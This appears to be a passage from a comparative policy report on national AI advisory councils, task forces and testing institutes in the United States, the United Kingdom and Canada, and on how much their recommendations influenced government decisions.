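| Science | A funding strategy and a coordinating body across agencies | A new national strategic plan for AI research |
| Health | A White House subcommittee on health care; a revived task force on health IT | Standards work led by NIST in several fields, including health care |
| Government | A fully staffed Initiative Office; a testing scheme modelled on the one for cloud services | A formal role for the council of chief AI officers; shared purchasing tools; guidelines for agencies' own testing |
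| Small business | A task force under the Small Business Administration, with a library of tools | Meetings to encourage smaller firms to use openly available models |
| Governance | Guidelines for testing model security; more money for NIST's AI safety work; international alignment | More testing work for NIST; resistance to burdensome international rules |
| The American people | A "moonshot" announced at the Paris summit in February 2025; a public call for comment | No such moonshot |
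| Law enforcement | A White House task force on threats to people's digital safety | Guidance on deepfake evidence in court |

The plan comes closest to the committee's advice on science funding, testing within government and the science of AI safety. There, the committee was mostly asking agencies to continue or expand existing work. For example, the government had published national AI research plans in 2016, 2019 and 2023, so another one was likely anyway. The plan omits the committee's more distinctive proposals, such as the summit, the hackathons, the small business task force and the moonshot. The White House did ask for public comments in February 2025, but they were for the action plan that Trump had already ordered.

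The committee also missed much of what the administration cared about. None of the ten headings in its report concerned data centres, electricity supply or the export of American chips and models, which take up a large part of the plan. The members had used the president's first-term orders to predict what he would want, but his interests had changed by 2025. There is no good evidence that the report altered the plan.

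### A committee that exists but does not meet

The vote of 28 January 2025 appears to be the committee's last public act. NIST had no meetings scheduled when it updated the committee's page on 22 July 2026. On the page, NIST invites nominations and says that members may be asked for recommendations on topics in the Action Plan. It does not name any members there, and the list must be requested from NIST in writing.

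The committee still exists in law. The GAO counted the duty to establish it and appoint its members among the requirements in force in July 2025, and the Commerce Department lists it without the "Terminated" label it gives many other committees. The administration would need Congress to repeal that duty, but it can leave the committee idle without anyone's approval.

Many other committees fared worse. In February 2025 Trump signed an order to shrink the federal bureaucracy, and by Nature's count his administration then ended more than 100 advisory panels. The Department of Health and Human Services closed 77 in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, compared with two in fiscal 2024. The National Science Foundation closed 14 of 52 and NASA closed six of 11. The Energy Department replaced six specialist panels with one general committee. At the Commerce Department, 14 committees ended on 28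 February 2025 and four more on 30 September. No statute required the first 14. Riddle (2026), in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, reported that hundreds of experts had been dismissed across the government.

The surviving committees also met less in public. The health department held 91 open meetings in 2025, down from an average of 255 a year over the previous decade. NASA's committees met ten times, compared with an average of 35. In other cases the administration kept a committee and replaced its members. The health secretary dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine committee in June 2025, and in April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation.

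NAIAC's position most resembles that of the Scientific Management Review Board, which Congress created to advise the National Institutes of Health on its organisation. The institutes' leaders never formally closed the board, but they did not convene it in 2025, while they cancelled thousands of projects and centralised grant review. Statute protected both bodies from abolition but did not oblige anyone to consult them.

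Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, defended the closures by arguing that the government's "glut" of committees had done little to inform policy during the pandemic. This may be true of some. Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of the science policy office at the National Institutes of Health, told Nature that panels can become obsolete and that agencies should review them regularly. But the administration published no measurement of which committees had influenced policy, and there are counterexamples. Juan Meza, a mathematician, recalled that his panel had warned the National Science Foundation about a lack of support for mid-sized laboratories, and that the foundation responded in 2016 with a programme to fund them. In August 2025 the Energy Department closed another panel he served on.

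### The President's science council

While these committees closed, Trump revived an older one, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the White House on science policy in general. Every president since George W. Bush has had one. Trump signed the executive order re-establishing it in January 2025 but appointed no members for 14 months. During that time, House Democrat Valerie Foushee complained in a letter that the council had not "undertaken any public efforts" to preserve American leadership in science.

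The White House announced the first 13 members on 25 March 2026, and Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists them:

- Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta
- Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google
- Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, which both design AI chips
- Michael Dell, whose company sells servers
- the investor Marc Andreessen
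- Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, who run nuclear energy companies
- David Friedberg, a former head of an agricultural data company
- Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase
- John Martinis, a quantum physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara

Catz had also served on the National Security Commission. Martinis, who won a share of the Nobel Prize in 2025, is the only university scientist. By contrast, 19 of the 28 members of Biden's council and seven of the 13 members of Trump's first were academics, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. Previous presidents also appointed people from industry, but Taylor notes that these were usually research directors or chief technology officers, who know the science better than chief executives. The order allows up to 24 members, so Trump could still change the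 balance.

The members' business interests are unusually large. R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026) found that all 13 stood to gain from the growth of AI. Brin, Zuckerberg, Ellison, Dell and Huang were together worth $874 billion in March 2026. Dell's company had more than $43 billion of unfilled orders for AI servers. Oracle, the only company with two seats, had agreed to provide OpenAI with over $300 billion of computing infrastructure. David Sacks, the investor and White House adviser whom Trump named as co-chair, had declared 708 investments in technology companies, according to a New York Times analysis cited by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. The other co-chair, Michael Kratsios, directs the White House science office.

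Two of the security commission's members had abstained, but abstention would not work on this council because, by R&D World's count, every member had a financial interest in AI, so nobody would be left to vote. Kenny Evans, who co-wrote *Public advocates, private advisors*, was not surprised by the list of members, since a president's council has historically reflected his priorities.

The science council's members are volunteers. Subcommittees do most of the work, often outside the open-meeting rules, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a government-funded research centre, prepare most of the text of the council's reports. Unlike NAIAC, the council has a capable secretariat and direct access to the White House. It is much less clear that it could tell the White House something its members' companies would dislike.

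### An AI risk report for the Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force of officials rather than an advisory council, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior technology official, is a vice chair. Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor are the other two leaders. Stan (2026) writes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. Trump promised it would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). If all its members are federal employees, the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply, and the task force can meet in private.

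The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for its work, and agreed to commission the science council to write a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third is the most awkward for the council, because its members' companies include Meta and Google, which build frontier models, and several suppliers of the computers that run them.

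Congress had created NAIAC specifically to advise the President on AI, and NIST's page offers its members' recommendations on AI security. The White House instead asked a general science council whose members the President had chosen himself. It was also drawing on government staff. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the federal AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

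The force started on policy without waiting for the council. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but that Michael took on the job of building a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents. When the members met again on 12 November, he described progress on national standards for such reports. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Both measures fall within the subjects of the council's report, so the force may settle them before hearing from the council.

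By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the council had delivered its report, though it was not yet late. The 120-day deadline applies to the task force and falls around 12 February 2027, and neither Gold nor Stan mentions a separate deadline for the council. The council would have to report well before then to affect the task force's decisions.

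## The United Kingdom: a council closed and advisers brought inside

The British government set up an AI Council in 2019 and closed it four years later. By then the government had begun to build its own technical team to test AI models, and in 2024 it asked one entrepreneur to write its AI plan. Britain has therefore tried both part-time outside advisers and advisers who work inside or close to government.

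The AI Council came out of the AI Sector Deal, a 2018 agreement between the government and the AI industry worth nearly £1 billion. Unlike Britain's climate and drugs advisers, it had no basis in statute, so ministers could close it without asking Parliament. Under the council's terms of reference, ministers in the business and digital departments chose the chair, and ministers and the chair invited the members. The members were volunteers and did not represent their employers.

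The last membership list, on the UK government's *AI Council* page, has 19 names. Tabitha Goldstaub, who co-founded the technology events company CogX, was the chair. Industry members included Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind, Marc Warner of the AI company Faculty and Adrian Joseph of BT. Wendy Hall, Neil Lawrence and Nick Jennings were university computer scientists. Adrian Smith ran the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and Mark Walport had been the government's chief scientific adviser. The members had contacts and knowledge but very little time for the council. Under its terms, each was expected to give about two days a quarter. That is roughly 150 working days a year for all 19 members combined, less than one full-time official works.

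A few civil servants from the Office for AI, the unit in charge of AI policy across government, served as the secretariat, mainly arranging and minuting meetings and handling papers. Under the terms, members also had to keep the Office informed of their likely findings so that the government would be ready to respond. Officials could therefore learn of a recommendation and argue about it before it was written.

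Departments had to answer the council's recommendations at its next quarterly meeting, whereas American law gives the President a year. But the terms did not require departments to give reasons or reply in public. Council members worked under a "presumption of openness", yet they could not disclose a paper until the secretariat had released it. The published minutes summarise discussions without recording who argued for what.

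### From the Roadmap to the National AI Strategy

The council's main advice was its Roadmap of January 2021. In it, the AI Council (2021) called for a national AI strategy and made 16 recommendations on its contents, drawing on the views of more than 100 other experts. The UK government published its *National AI Strategy* (2021) that September. The table compares the two.

| What the council recommended | What the government put in the strategy | Result |
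|---|---|---|
| 1. More public investment, sustained over time; access to foreign talent | A National AI Research and Innovation Programme to align existing funders, with no total budget; new visa routes | Partly taken up |
| 2. A regional network for the Turing Institute, with assured long-term funding | The Turing as hub of a national network; no such assurance | Network taken up, funding dropped |
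| 3. AI in "moonshots", high-risk research programmes | A promise to consider AI in existing plans for "Innovation Missions"; a public list of AI challenges | Weakened |
| 4. A ten-year programme of advanced training | Continued support for existing courses and fellowships | Dropped |
| 5. Detailed tracking of diversity | Continued support for existing schemes | Tracking dropped |
| 6. AI literacy for everyone, with an online academy | Support for computing lessons, careers advice and short courses | Academy dropped |
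| 7. Better infrastructure for sharing data | A policy framework on access to data | Already planned |
| 8. Leadership on data governance | A consultation on data law; research on data trusts | Already under way |
| 9. Public scrutiny of automated decisions | Work towards a transparency standard for government algorithms | Already planned |
| 10. A thoughtful position among AI nations | Cooperation with the United States and international bodies; a pilot hub for technical standards | Too vague to judge |
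| 11. More AI capability in companies of all sizes | A new programme for sectors that use little AI | Taken up |
| 12. Support for start-ups | Studies of their funding and of national computing needs | Taken up as studies |
| 13. Better public purchasing of AI | A pilot training workshop for buyers; an existing purchasing scheme | Mostly existing work |
| 14. AI to help reach net zero | AI to be considered in missions on energy and climate | Weakened |
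| 15. AI for defence and security | A defence AI strategy and a defence AI centre | Planned separately |
| 16. AI in healthcare | A health AI strategy from the NHS AI Lab | Already under way |

Several of the matches would probably have happened without the council. The health secretary had announced £250 million for the NHS AI Lab in August 2019. The transparency standard fulfilled a commitment made in the National Data Strategy of September 2020, four months before the Roadmap. On research funding, the council told the government to build on a forthcoming review by UK Research and Innovation, the public agency that would run the new programme.

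Two matches have a more specific link to the council. In the full text of the AI Council's *AI Roadmap*, members suggested that the Turing act as headquarters and convenor for a network of centres around the country. The government's version, with the Turing as a hub "convening and coordinating" regional groups, is close in design and wording. The government also cited the Roadmap for the claim that British AI companies struggled to raise money after their first rounds of investment, and promised to study the problem and report by autumn 2022. A study is a small commitment, but the question seems to have come from the council.

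Most of the proposals the government dropped would have committed it for years. The council thought demand justified five to ten times as many places in advanced AI training as a 2017 review had proposed, and wanted the commitment to last at least a decade. The government promised only to continue what it was already doing. It also left out a proposal for tax relief on retraining. The council could not persuade the government to commit to long-term funding.

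The largest match is the strategy itself. The government acknowledged that a national strategy had been the council's "central call" and thanked it for a "central role in gathering evidence". This is the council's strongest claim to have influenced a decision, but the acknowledgement is weak evidence because the Office for AI both published the strategy and supplied the council's secretariat. Britain would probably have written a strategy eventually, since Germany and France already had one and Scotland was preparing its own, though the council may have brought it forward.

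According to the AI Council's minutes (2021), officials presented the strategy's three themes and planned actions on 9 September, about two weeks before publication. Members discussed timing, the "overall narrative" and their own part in carrying out the strategy. The minutes do not record any changes that members requested or any response from officials, so they do not show whether the council changed the strategy.

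The government went further than its advisers had asked on one subject, catastrophic risk from AI, which none of the 16 recommendations covered. In the strategy, ministers said they took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can match people across most intellectual work, if its goals did not fit human ones. They assigned the Office for AI to coordinate work on such risks. The idea that later produced Britain's most important AI institution therefore did not come from the Roadmap.

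The government also promised to "renew and strengthen" the council, which was to hold the government to account for carrying out the strategy. The council held its last meeting 21 months later.

### Why the council closed

In March 2023 the government announced in a white paper on AI regulation that it would review the council's role. On 13 June the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague called for the council to be dissolved. In *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), a report from Blair's policy institute, they also urged ministers to rely more on leading technology companies.

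The council held its last meeting eight days later. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2023), a senior official told members that the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted a "more flexible structure". The department would ask experts from across the technology sector for advice as needed, and members could become individual advisers. The members replied that any new arrangement should provide "critical challenge". They spent the rest of the 90-minute meeting advising on regulators and AI safety research.

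Ministers explained the decision on 7 July in a short notice, the UK government's *AI Council* (2023). They said that members' terms were ending, that the department needed advice on more than AI, and that a new Foundation Model Taskforce would lead on AI safety. The first reason is weak. Under the council's rules, members were expected to serve no more than two terms of up to three years, so many could have stayed, and ministers could have replaced the others. The real change was that the government now preferred to choose an expert for each question. That is quicker for officials, but advisers consulted one by one cannot agree on a joint position or meet to ask what happened to their last recommendation.

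Carter's trade press article, *UK Gov Establishing “Wider Group of Expertise” In Lieu of AI Council*, reported the council's closure together with the Blair and Hague report, which came out at around the same time. But the government had announced its review three months before the report, and officials already had a replacement to present on 21 June. The closure matched the report's recommendation, but little evidence suggests that the report caused it.

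### Did the council miss large language models?

Blair and Hague argued that the government's advisers had failed at their main task. They wrote that "advisory mechanisms" had missed both transformers, the neural network design behind most recent progress, and large language models, the text generators built on it, "until ChatGPT was headline news". They blamed the source of the advisers' expertise, because neural networks had long been unfashionable in British universities and most people who understood the newest systems worked in companies.

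The Roadmap gives this charge some support. None of its 16 recommendations mentions language models, although it came out more than three years after the first transformer and seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3, which showed what very large language models could do. The Roadmap recognised that recent advances had come from vastly larger datasets and more computing power, but it wanted the Turing to "leap-frog" current methods by working on machine learning from small datasets and on neural interfaces.

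The council's later work was better than Blair and Hague implied. It sent ministers a memo on large language models in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and recommended that Britain build a national capability in them. A subgroup under Lawrence developed the idea in the AI Council's April 2023 briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity*. Foundation models are large models, including language models, that developers can adapt to many tasks.

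The briefing proposed a national "proving ground" where scientists would test such models before companies deployed them. The idea came from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which the United States founded in 1915 and later absorbed into NASA. It began as a research committee and went on to run wind tunnels and flight tests. It tested aircraft that others had built, and its test pilots worked closely with its engineers. The council wanted the same arrangement for AI, with well-known scientists, generous facilities and close contact with industry.

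The accusation is roughly right about the dates, because the memo came after ChatGPT and did not predict it, but it is unfair about how the council behaved afterwards. The memo reached ministers about three months before they announced a taskforce on the subject. The briefing welcomed that taskforce and offered its authors' networks to help, without claiming to have caused it. No public document links the memo to the decision, and by early 2023 ministers could read about ChatGPT in the newspapers.

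Blair and Hague may not have known about the memo or the briefing. The government's page for the council lists three reports but neither of these documents. The briefing is on the website of a Cambridge machine learning group. If the council had been free to publish the memo in December 2022, it could have shown its critics a dated public warning the following June.

### The data ethics board

In September 2023 the government disbanded another group of outside advisers, the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that worked on the trustworthy use of data and AI. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* (2023), the board officially closed on 9 September without a public announcement, although members had heard in August. Officials changed the board's web page in a way that sent no alert to subscribers.

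Lawrence was the board's interim chair as well as a member of the AI Council. He told Recorded Future News, which broke the story, that before the decision he had "strong suspicions" about the board's future but "there was no conversation with me". The department replied that members had served for a fixed term and that it was now drawing on a broader group of experts. It had given almost the same explanation for closing the council.

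A former member, speaking anonymously, described a longer decline. Since the first appointments in 2018, the board had dealt with four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. Members had expected the centre to become a statutory or arm's-length body, but in 2023 the department absorbed it completely. The centre produced a transparency standard for public algorithms, but few public bodies adopted it and ministers did not promote it in their white paper. The former member had no complaint about the centre's staff, who had taken the board's advice seriously. The problem was that ministers were distant and the staff could not make other departments act.

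The former member also thought the Prime Minister's office had turned to existential risks because they were easier to discuss than the government's own use of algorithms. The Next Web's *UK quietly dismisses independent AI advisory board, alarming tech sector* (2023) quoted Natalie Cramp, who ran the data company Profusion, as saying the government had no coherent strategy for data and AI.

Ministers have since appointed other unpaid advisers on narrower subjects. The UK government's *AI Energy Council terms of reference* set an initial term of 12 months for members and allow them to discuss only information that is fit for public release. The government asked members of another panel, which advises on responsible AI in public services, to give one or two hours a month. A junior minister was to attend the meetings, so members had direct access to a minister, but they could hardly do much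 research in so few hours.

### A testing institute inside government

The Foundation Model Taskforce started with £100 million. Blair and Hague thought this was too little, pointing out that it was less than a tenth of Google DeepMind's annual budget. They also wanted the taskforce's head to report directly to the prime minister. By September 2023 ministers had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and given it an advisory board drawn from industry, universities and national security. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

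The institute had more than 100 technical staff by January 2026, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report. Some had come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It had tested 30 frontier models, and the government had given it £240 million in the 2025 spending review.

The institute resembles the proving ground the council had proposed, since it tests models that private companies have built. But Blair and Hague had also proposed a national testing laboratory, called Sentinel, and the government had announced the taskforce before either document appeared. This evidence gives little reason to credit either document with the institute's creation.

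The institute has also won the trust of some developers and done two things that few volunteer councils could have done. It was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*. It also convened more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 governments.

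Bringing the expertise inside government makes it less independent. The institute's staff work for the government, and ministers decide its budget and priorities. If it depends on companies for early access to their models, it may also hesitate to embarrass them. The institute's effect on decisions is still hard to see. In the progress report, the government counted staff, models tested and scientific papers, which measure the institute's work but not what ministers did with the results.

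### Fifty recommendations from one adviser

After Labour won the 2024 election, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned an AI plan from Matt Clifford. BCS's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes Clifford as an entrepreneur and the chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science for the government. His plan, published in January 2025, made 50 recommendations. ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs* reported at the time that the government planned to implement all 50.

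No other AI advice in Britain was received so well. Ministers must have read the plan and agreed their answer before it was published, so Clifford had ample opportunity to find out what they would accept. Because the government refused none of his recommendations, its acceptances are weak evidence of his influence, and some of the plan's results were already under way. The government counts the opening of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025 among its achievements, but its Conservative predecessor had announced the machine in 2023.

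Another supercomputer, in Edinburgh, is a better candidate for a decision that advice changed. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved a Conservative plan for a very powerful machine there. Clifford then proposed a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030, and ministers later committed £750 million to a national supercomputer in the city. The reversal suggests that something changed their minds, but researchers had also protested against the cancellation, so the pressure did not come from Clifford alone.

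By the official count of 29 January 2026, the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments. Progress was slower on regulation, where it had met only half, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted in its *AI report card update* (2026). For example, the government had asked for evidence on a "sandbox" where companies could test, under supervision, AI products that current rules hinder, but it was still working on the scheme with regulators.

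The count also overstates progress, because the government can meet a commitment long before anyone benefits from it. Li (2026) objected in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that Britain would be leading the world if success were measured by activity. By January the government had designated five AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres can get planning permission and electricity more easily. In July, Cavanaugh and Singer wrote that some data centre projects still faced 15-year waits for a grid connection, and that the thousands of jobs promised to the north-east had not arrived. Other results are more tangible. AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, about 2.4 million scans.

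Even so, three-quarters in a year is far more than the AI Council could claim for its Roadmap. The minister who would receive Clifford's plan had commissioned it, and the government had just taken office, wanted a programme and publicly promised to act on everything in the plan. It then published its progress on each item. The council wrote its 16 recommendations for ministers who had made no such promise, and several of the recommendations were too vague to track.

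Clifford's role also raised a conflict of interest. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that invests in technology start-ups, and his plan favoured public support for AI companies. The Sovereign AI Unit, which the government set up under the plan, has up to £500 million to invest in and otherwise support AI companies. An investor in start-ups could expect to gain from such a policy even without favouring a particular company.

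The usual reply is that people who understand the industry tend to work or invest in it, so a government that excludes them will get worse advice. Blair and Hague made this case in 2023, but to limit conflicts of interest they also wanted a code of conduct for industry experts on temporary government postings, and more public research so that ministers could consult people without a commercial stake. Two members of the American security commission had stood aside from parts of its report, but Clifford could not do the same with the plan because he was its only author.

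## Canada: from a volunteer council to the Prime Minister's own

Canada, unlike Britain, kept its volunteer AI council, the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2019. It added three more advisory bodies in 2025 and 2026. When the government created the council, the law firm Dentons wrote that the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), would lead it in partnership with several other departments, including the foreign ministry. ISED now controls most of what the council does.

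Under ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the industry minister appoints the members and picks the co-chairs. Members are volunteers who serve for two years, with a possible second term, and meet by videoconference four to six times a year. ISED officials serve as the secretariat, do the research, draft any reports and may "provide direction on the program of work". The council cannot publish a report without ISED's approval, and the terms do not require the government to respond.

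The council has published very little formal advice. Instead, officials write a short summary of each meeting and post it online. ISED's *Meeting summaries* has 11 of them, from November 2021 to June 2025. They report what "members" said without naming anyone, and seldom record whether the members agreed or what the department did next. Officials or the minister presented at all 11 meetings. The main exception to this pattern was a working group on public awareness of AI, which held its own consultations and produced recommendations.

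Some presentations came too late for advice to matter. In June 2025 members heard about an AI strategy for the public service that the government was already carrying out, and about a statement on AI that the G7 leaders had already published. There are no summaries for the 19 months before that meeting, when Parliament was considering Canada's first general AI law and the government opened its AI Safety Institute.

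### Consulted on themes, briefed on the bill

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as one part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the privacy law for businesses. AIDA would have required people who developed or ran "high-impact" AI systems to reduce the risks of harm and biased output. Critics objected that it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which the industry department (ISED) expected would take about two years to develop.

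The council met twice on the subject before the bill appeared. On 2 March 2022, officials asked for views on children's data and on possible ways to govern AI. They returned on 25 May with three themes that "could form the basis of future regulatory frameworks": how to define an AI system, how to deal with high-risk systems, and what a responsible AI programme should contain. The members wanted a broad definition and said any framework should cover bias. They advised against regulating a fixed list of harms and suggested a more flexible system in which the state would license private certifiers.

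Neither summary mentions a bill. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who sat on the council, said the following year that the government had put AIDA forward without consultation (Hemmadi, 2023, *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law*). *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) also reports that the government held no public consultation before June 2022 and that AIDA surprised Canada's AI researchers. Scassa's complaint is compatible with the summaries, since officials had asked the council about subjects the bill would cover but apparently not about the bill itself. A law of this kind takes months to draft, so officials had probably settled most of the text by 25 May.

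The bill did cover bias, as the members had advised. But bias was a standard concern in AI policy by 2022, and the members noted that companies increasingly assessed their systems for it.

According to the published summaries, officials first presented AIDA to the council in February 2023, eight months after Champagne had introduced it. Members asked detailed questions and raised several objections. In November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent a parliamentary committee a long set of amendments and a guide explaining the reasons for them. Four of the amendments resemble points council members had made.

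| What council members said | What the amendments did | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Define AI more broadly than software, as the OECD does (May 2022) | Moved the definition closer to the OECD's new one | Businesses wanted international alignment, and Canada had helped to negotiate the new definition |
| Will the law cover collective and environmental harms? (February 2023) | Required the cabinet to weigh social harms before changing the list of high-impact systems | Other groups had already raised this, as officials told the members |
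| The bill deals too much with development and too little with misuse (February 2023) | Clarified the duties of each party that builds, sells or runs a system | Officials had already named the division of these duties as a key area for regulation |
| Even small experiments would carry a heavy burden (April 2023) | Applied the duties only once a system was on the market or in use | Start-ups had complained directly, and the EU's AI Act took the same approach |

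The council made all four points before the amendments, but each also has another plausible source. ISED held over 300 invitation-only meetings on the bill after June 2022, and in his covering letter Champagne attributed the most consistent request, for more clarity, to "stakeholders and parliamentarians". This evidence doesn't show that the government adopted any of the four points because of the council.

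The amendments went against the council's advice on another point. Members had warned in 2022 against concentrating on specific uses of AI, but the minister proposed to define high-impact systems by seven classes of use, including hiring, health care and policing. The cabinet would be able to change the list. The council met once more on 24 November 2023, a few days before the amendments reached the committee. Officials explained what powers AIDA might give regulators, but the meeting summary includes no discussion of the amendments.

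The council may have had more influence on a voluntary code for companies that develop generative AI, systems that produce text or images. In February 2023, members complained that two years was too long to wait for enforceable rules, and officials answered that they could work on codes and standards in the meantime. By September, the government was consulting on such a code, which it described as a guardrail until AIDA passed. Officials asked members how well it reflected their earlier feedback, so the council had evidently commented on a previous version. This evidence of the council's influence is stronger than any for the AIDA amendments. Still, ChatGPT had made the need for interim rules obvious to many people outside the council, and the code bound only companies that chose to sign it.

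### The minister asks his advisers for help

On 14 April 2023 Champagne called what Hemmadi describes as an "emergency meeting" of the council in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, was then the council's co-chair and the scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute in the city. Four days later Mila published an open letter that urged members of Parliament to "strongly and urgently support" AIDA. Bengio was one of its 78 signatories.

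In an email seeking signatures, a Mila executive wrote that the minister "has solicited the support of [the] Council on Bill C-27". Officials left this request out of the published summary, recording only that members had discussed the importance of publicly advocating the law's swift passage. The minister was therefore using his advisers to influence Parliament, a form of symbolic use. Bengio's support may have been sincere, since he had been warning about advanced AI for months, but a council that campaigns for a minister's bill is badly placed to criticise it.

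The letter also revealed a disagreement that the anonymous summaries had hidden. Scassa saw the letter but did not sign it. She wanted a stronger law and objected that AIDA would leave enforcement to "the same minister who's responsible for supporting and encouraging AI innovation". Brandusescu and Sieber make a similar criticism of the bill's proposed AI and Data Commissioner, whom the minister would have appointed and whose powers would have depended on the minister's discretion.

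Bengio later took his own proposals to Parliament. According to IT World Canada's *Pass Canadian AI law as soon as possible, expert tells Parliament*, he wanted the definition of high-impact systems to include national security risks and threats to society. He also wanted developers to show that a system was safe before they had fully trained it. These requests were much more specific than most comments in the council's summaries, and anyone could compare them with the bill.

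Opposition to AIDA grew in the meantime. Only nine of ISED's 300 or more meetings were with civil society groups. Government papers obtained by the researcher Blair Attard-Frost show that ISED planned "extensive consultations" for after the bill became law, according to Future of Good's *New documents show how ‘civil society’ contributed to draft AI and privacy*. ICLMG's *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024) reports that nearly 60 organisations, companies and experts asked the minister in April 2024 to withdraw the bill. The bill and its amendments died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025.

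### Bengio's safety group

Canada's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024. In February 2025, the government launched the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, chaired by Bengio, to advise both the institute and the industry minister. The Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) announced the group that March, along with new members for the older council.

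The group is much more specialised than the council. ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* lists ten members, most of them computer scientists. David Duvenaud had led a team at the AI company Anthropic that tested whether models behaved as intended, and Jeff Clune had managed research at OpenAI. Deborah Raji studies how to audit AI systems and hold their makers accountable. The group's mandate includes the institute's research priorities, and it is supposed to meet every six to eight weeks, more often than the council. Its members are also volunteers, and ISED again supplies the secretariat and must approve any report.

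The group has had no traceable effect on the institute. It cannot have caused the institute's creation, which came three months earlier. If the group kept to its schedule, it had met at least 12 times by December 2026. ISED has posted no summaries on the group's page, so outsiders have no dated advice to compare with the institute's research programme. The group may still have considerable influence in private, since it advises a technical body on technical questions and has a chair the institute would find hard to ignore.

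The older council has a slightly better claim to have influenced the institute's creation. At its November 2023 meeting, members called for more investment in safety research and first-rate testing of AI systems. Canada opened the institute a year later. But Britain had set up its own institute, also in November 2023, and the council's members cited the British safety summit, so the government had an obvious foreign model. The members also discussed Canada's need for "sovereign compute power", meaning computers under national control. The next federal budget included $2.4 billion for AI, mostly for computing. The meeting summary gives no amount, design or deadline that would help connect this spending to the council's discussion.

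### A strategy in thirty days

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017 and updated it in 2022. In September 2025 Evan Solomon, the country's first minister for AI, appointed an AI Strategy Task Force to help write a new one. He gave the task force 30 days and opened a public consultation for the same period. He planned to publish the strategy by the end of the year.

ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists 28 members, whom the government divided among eight themes. Three themes concerned business: adoption, commercialisation, and "scaling our champions and attracting investment". The others were research, safety and public trust, education, infrastructure, and security. The Advisory Council's co-chairs at the time, Diane Gutiw of the consulting company CGI and Olivier Blais of Moov.AI, both joined the task force.

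The task force's members consulted their own networks and wrote 32 separate reports instead of a joint one, according to Attard-Frost in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. This saved the time 28 people would have needed to agree on a text. It also meant that no recommendation had the whole group's backing and that the government could choose among the reports without rejecting the task force's advice.

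Critics immediately said that industry dominated the group. Scassa called it "skewed towards industry voices" in a Canadian Press report (2025) carried by CKOM. She also said that telling members to consult their networks "sounds a lot like insider networking". Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, liked the urgency but asked who would make sure every Canadian benefited. A spokesperson for Solomon replied that the members were diverse and came from different regions and sectors.

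By ISED's list, 11 of the 28 members worked for companies or investment firms, including Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, and the Royal Bank of Canada. Others led a trade association and an organisation for start-ups. Seven were academics, and one worked for a public sector union. Business was therefore the largest group, though company employees were not a majority. The choice of themes probably mattered more than the number of members from business. Only four members worked on safety and public trust, including Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau. None of the eight themes covered the environment, culture or workers' rights.

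The government made one quick change to the task force, adding a law student after Black academics protested that it had no Black member (Scassa, *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*).

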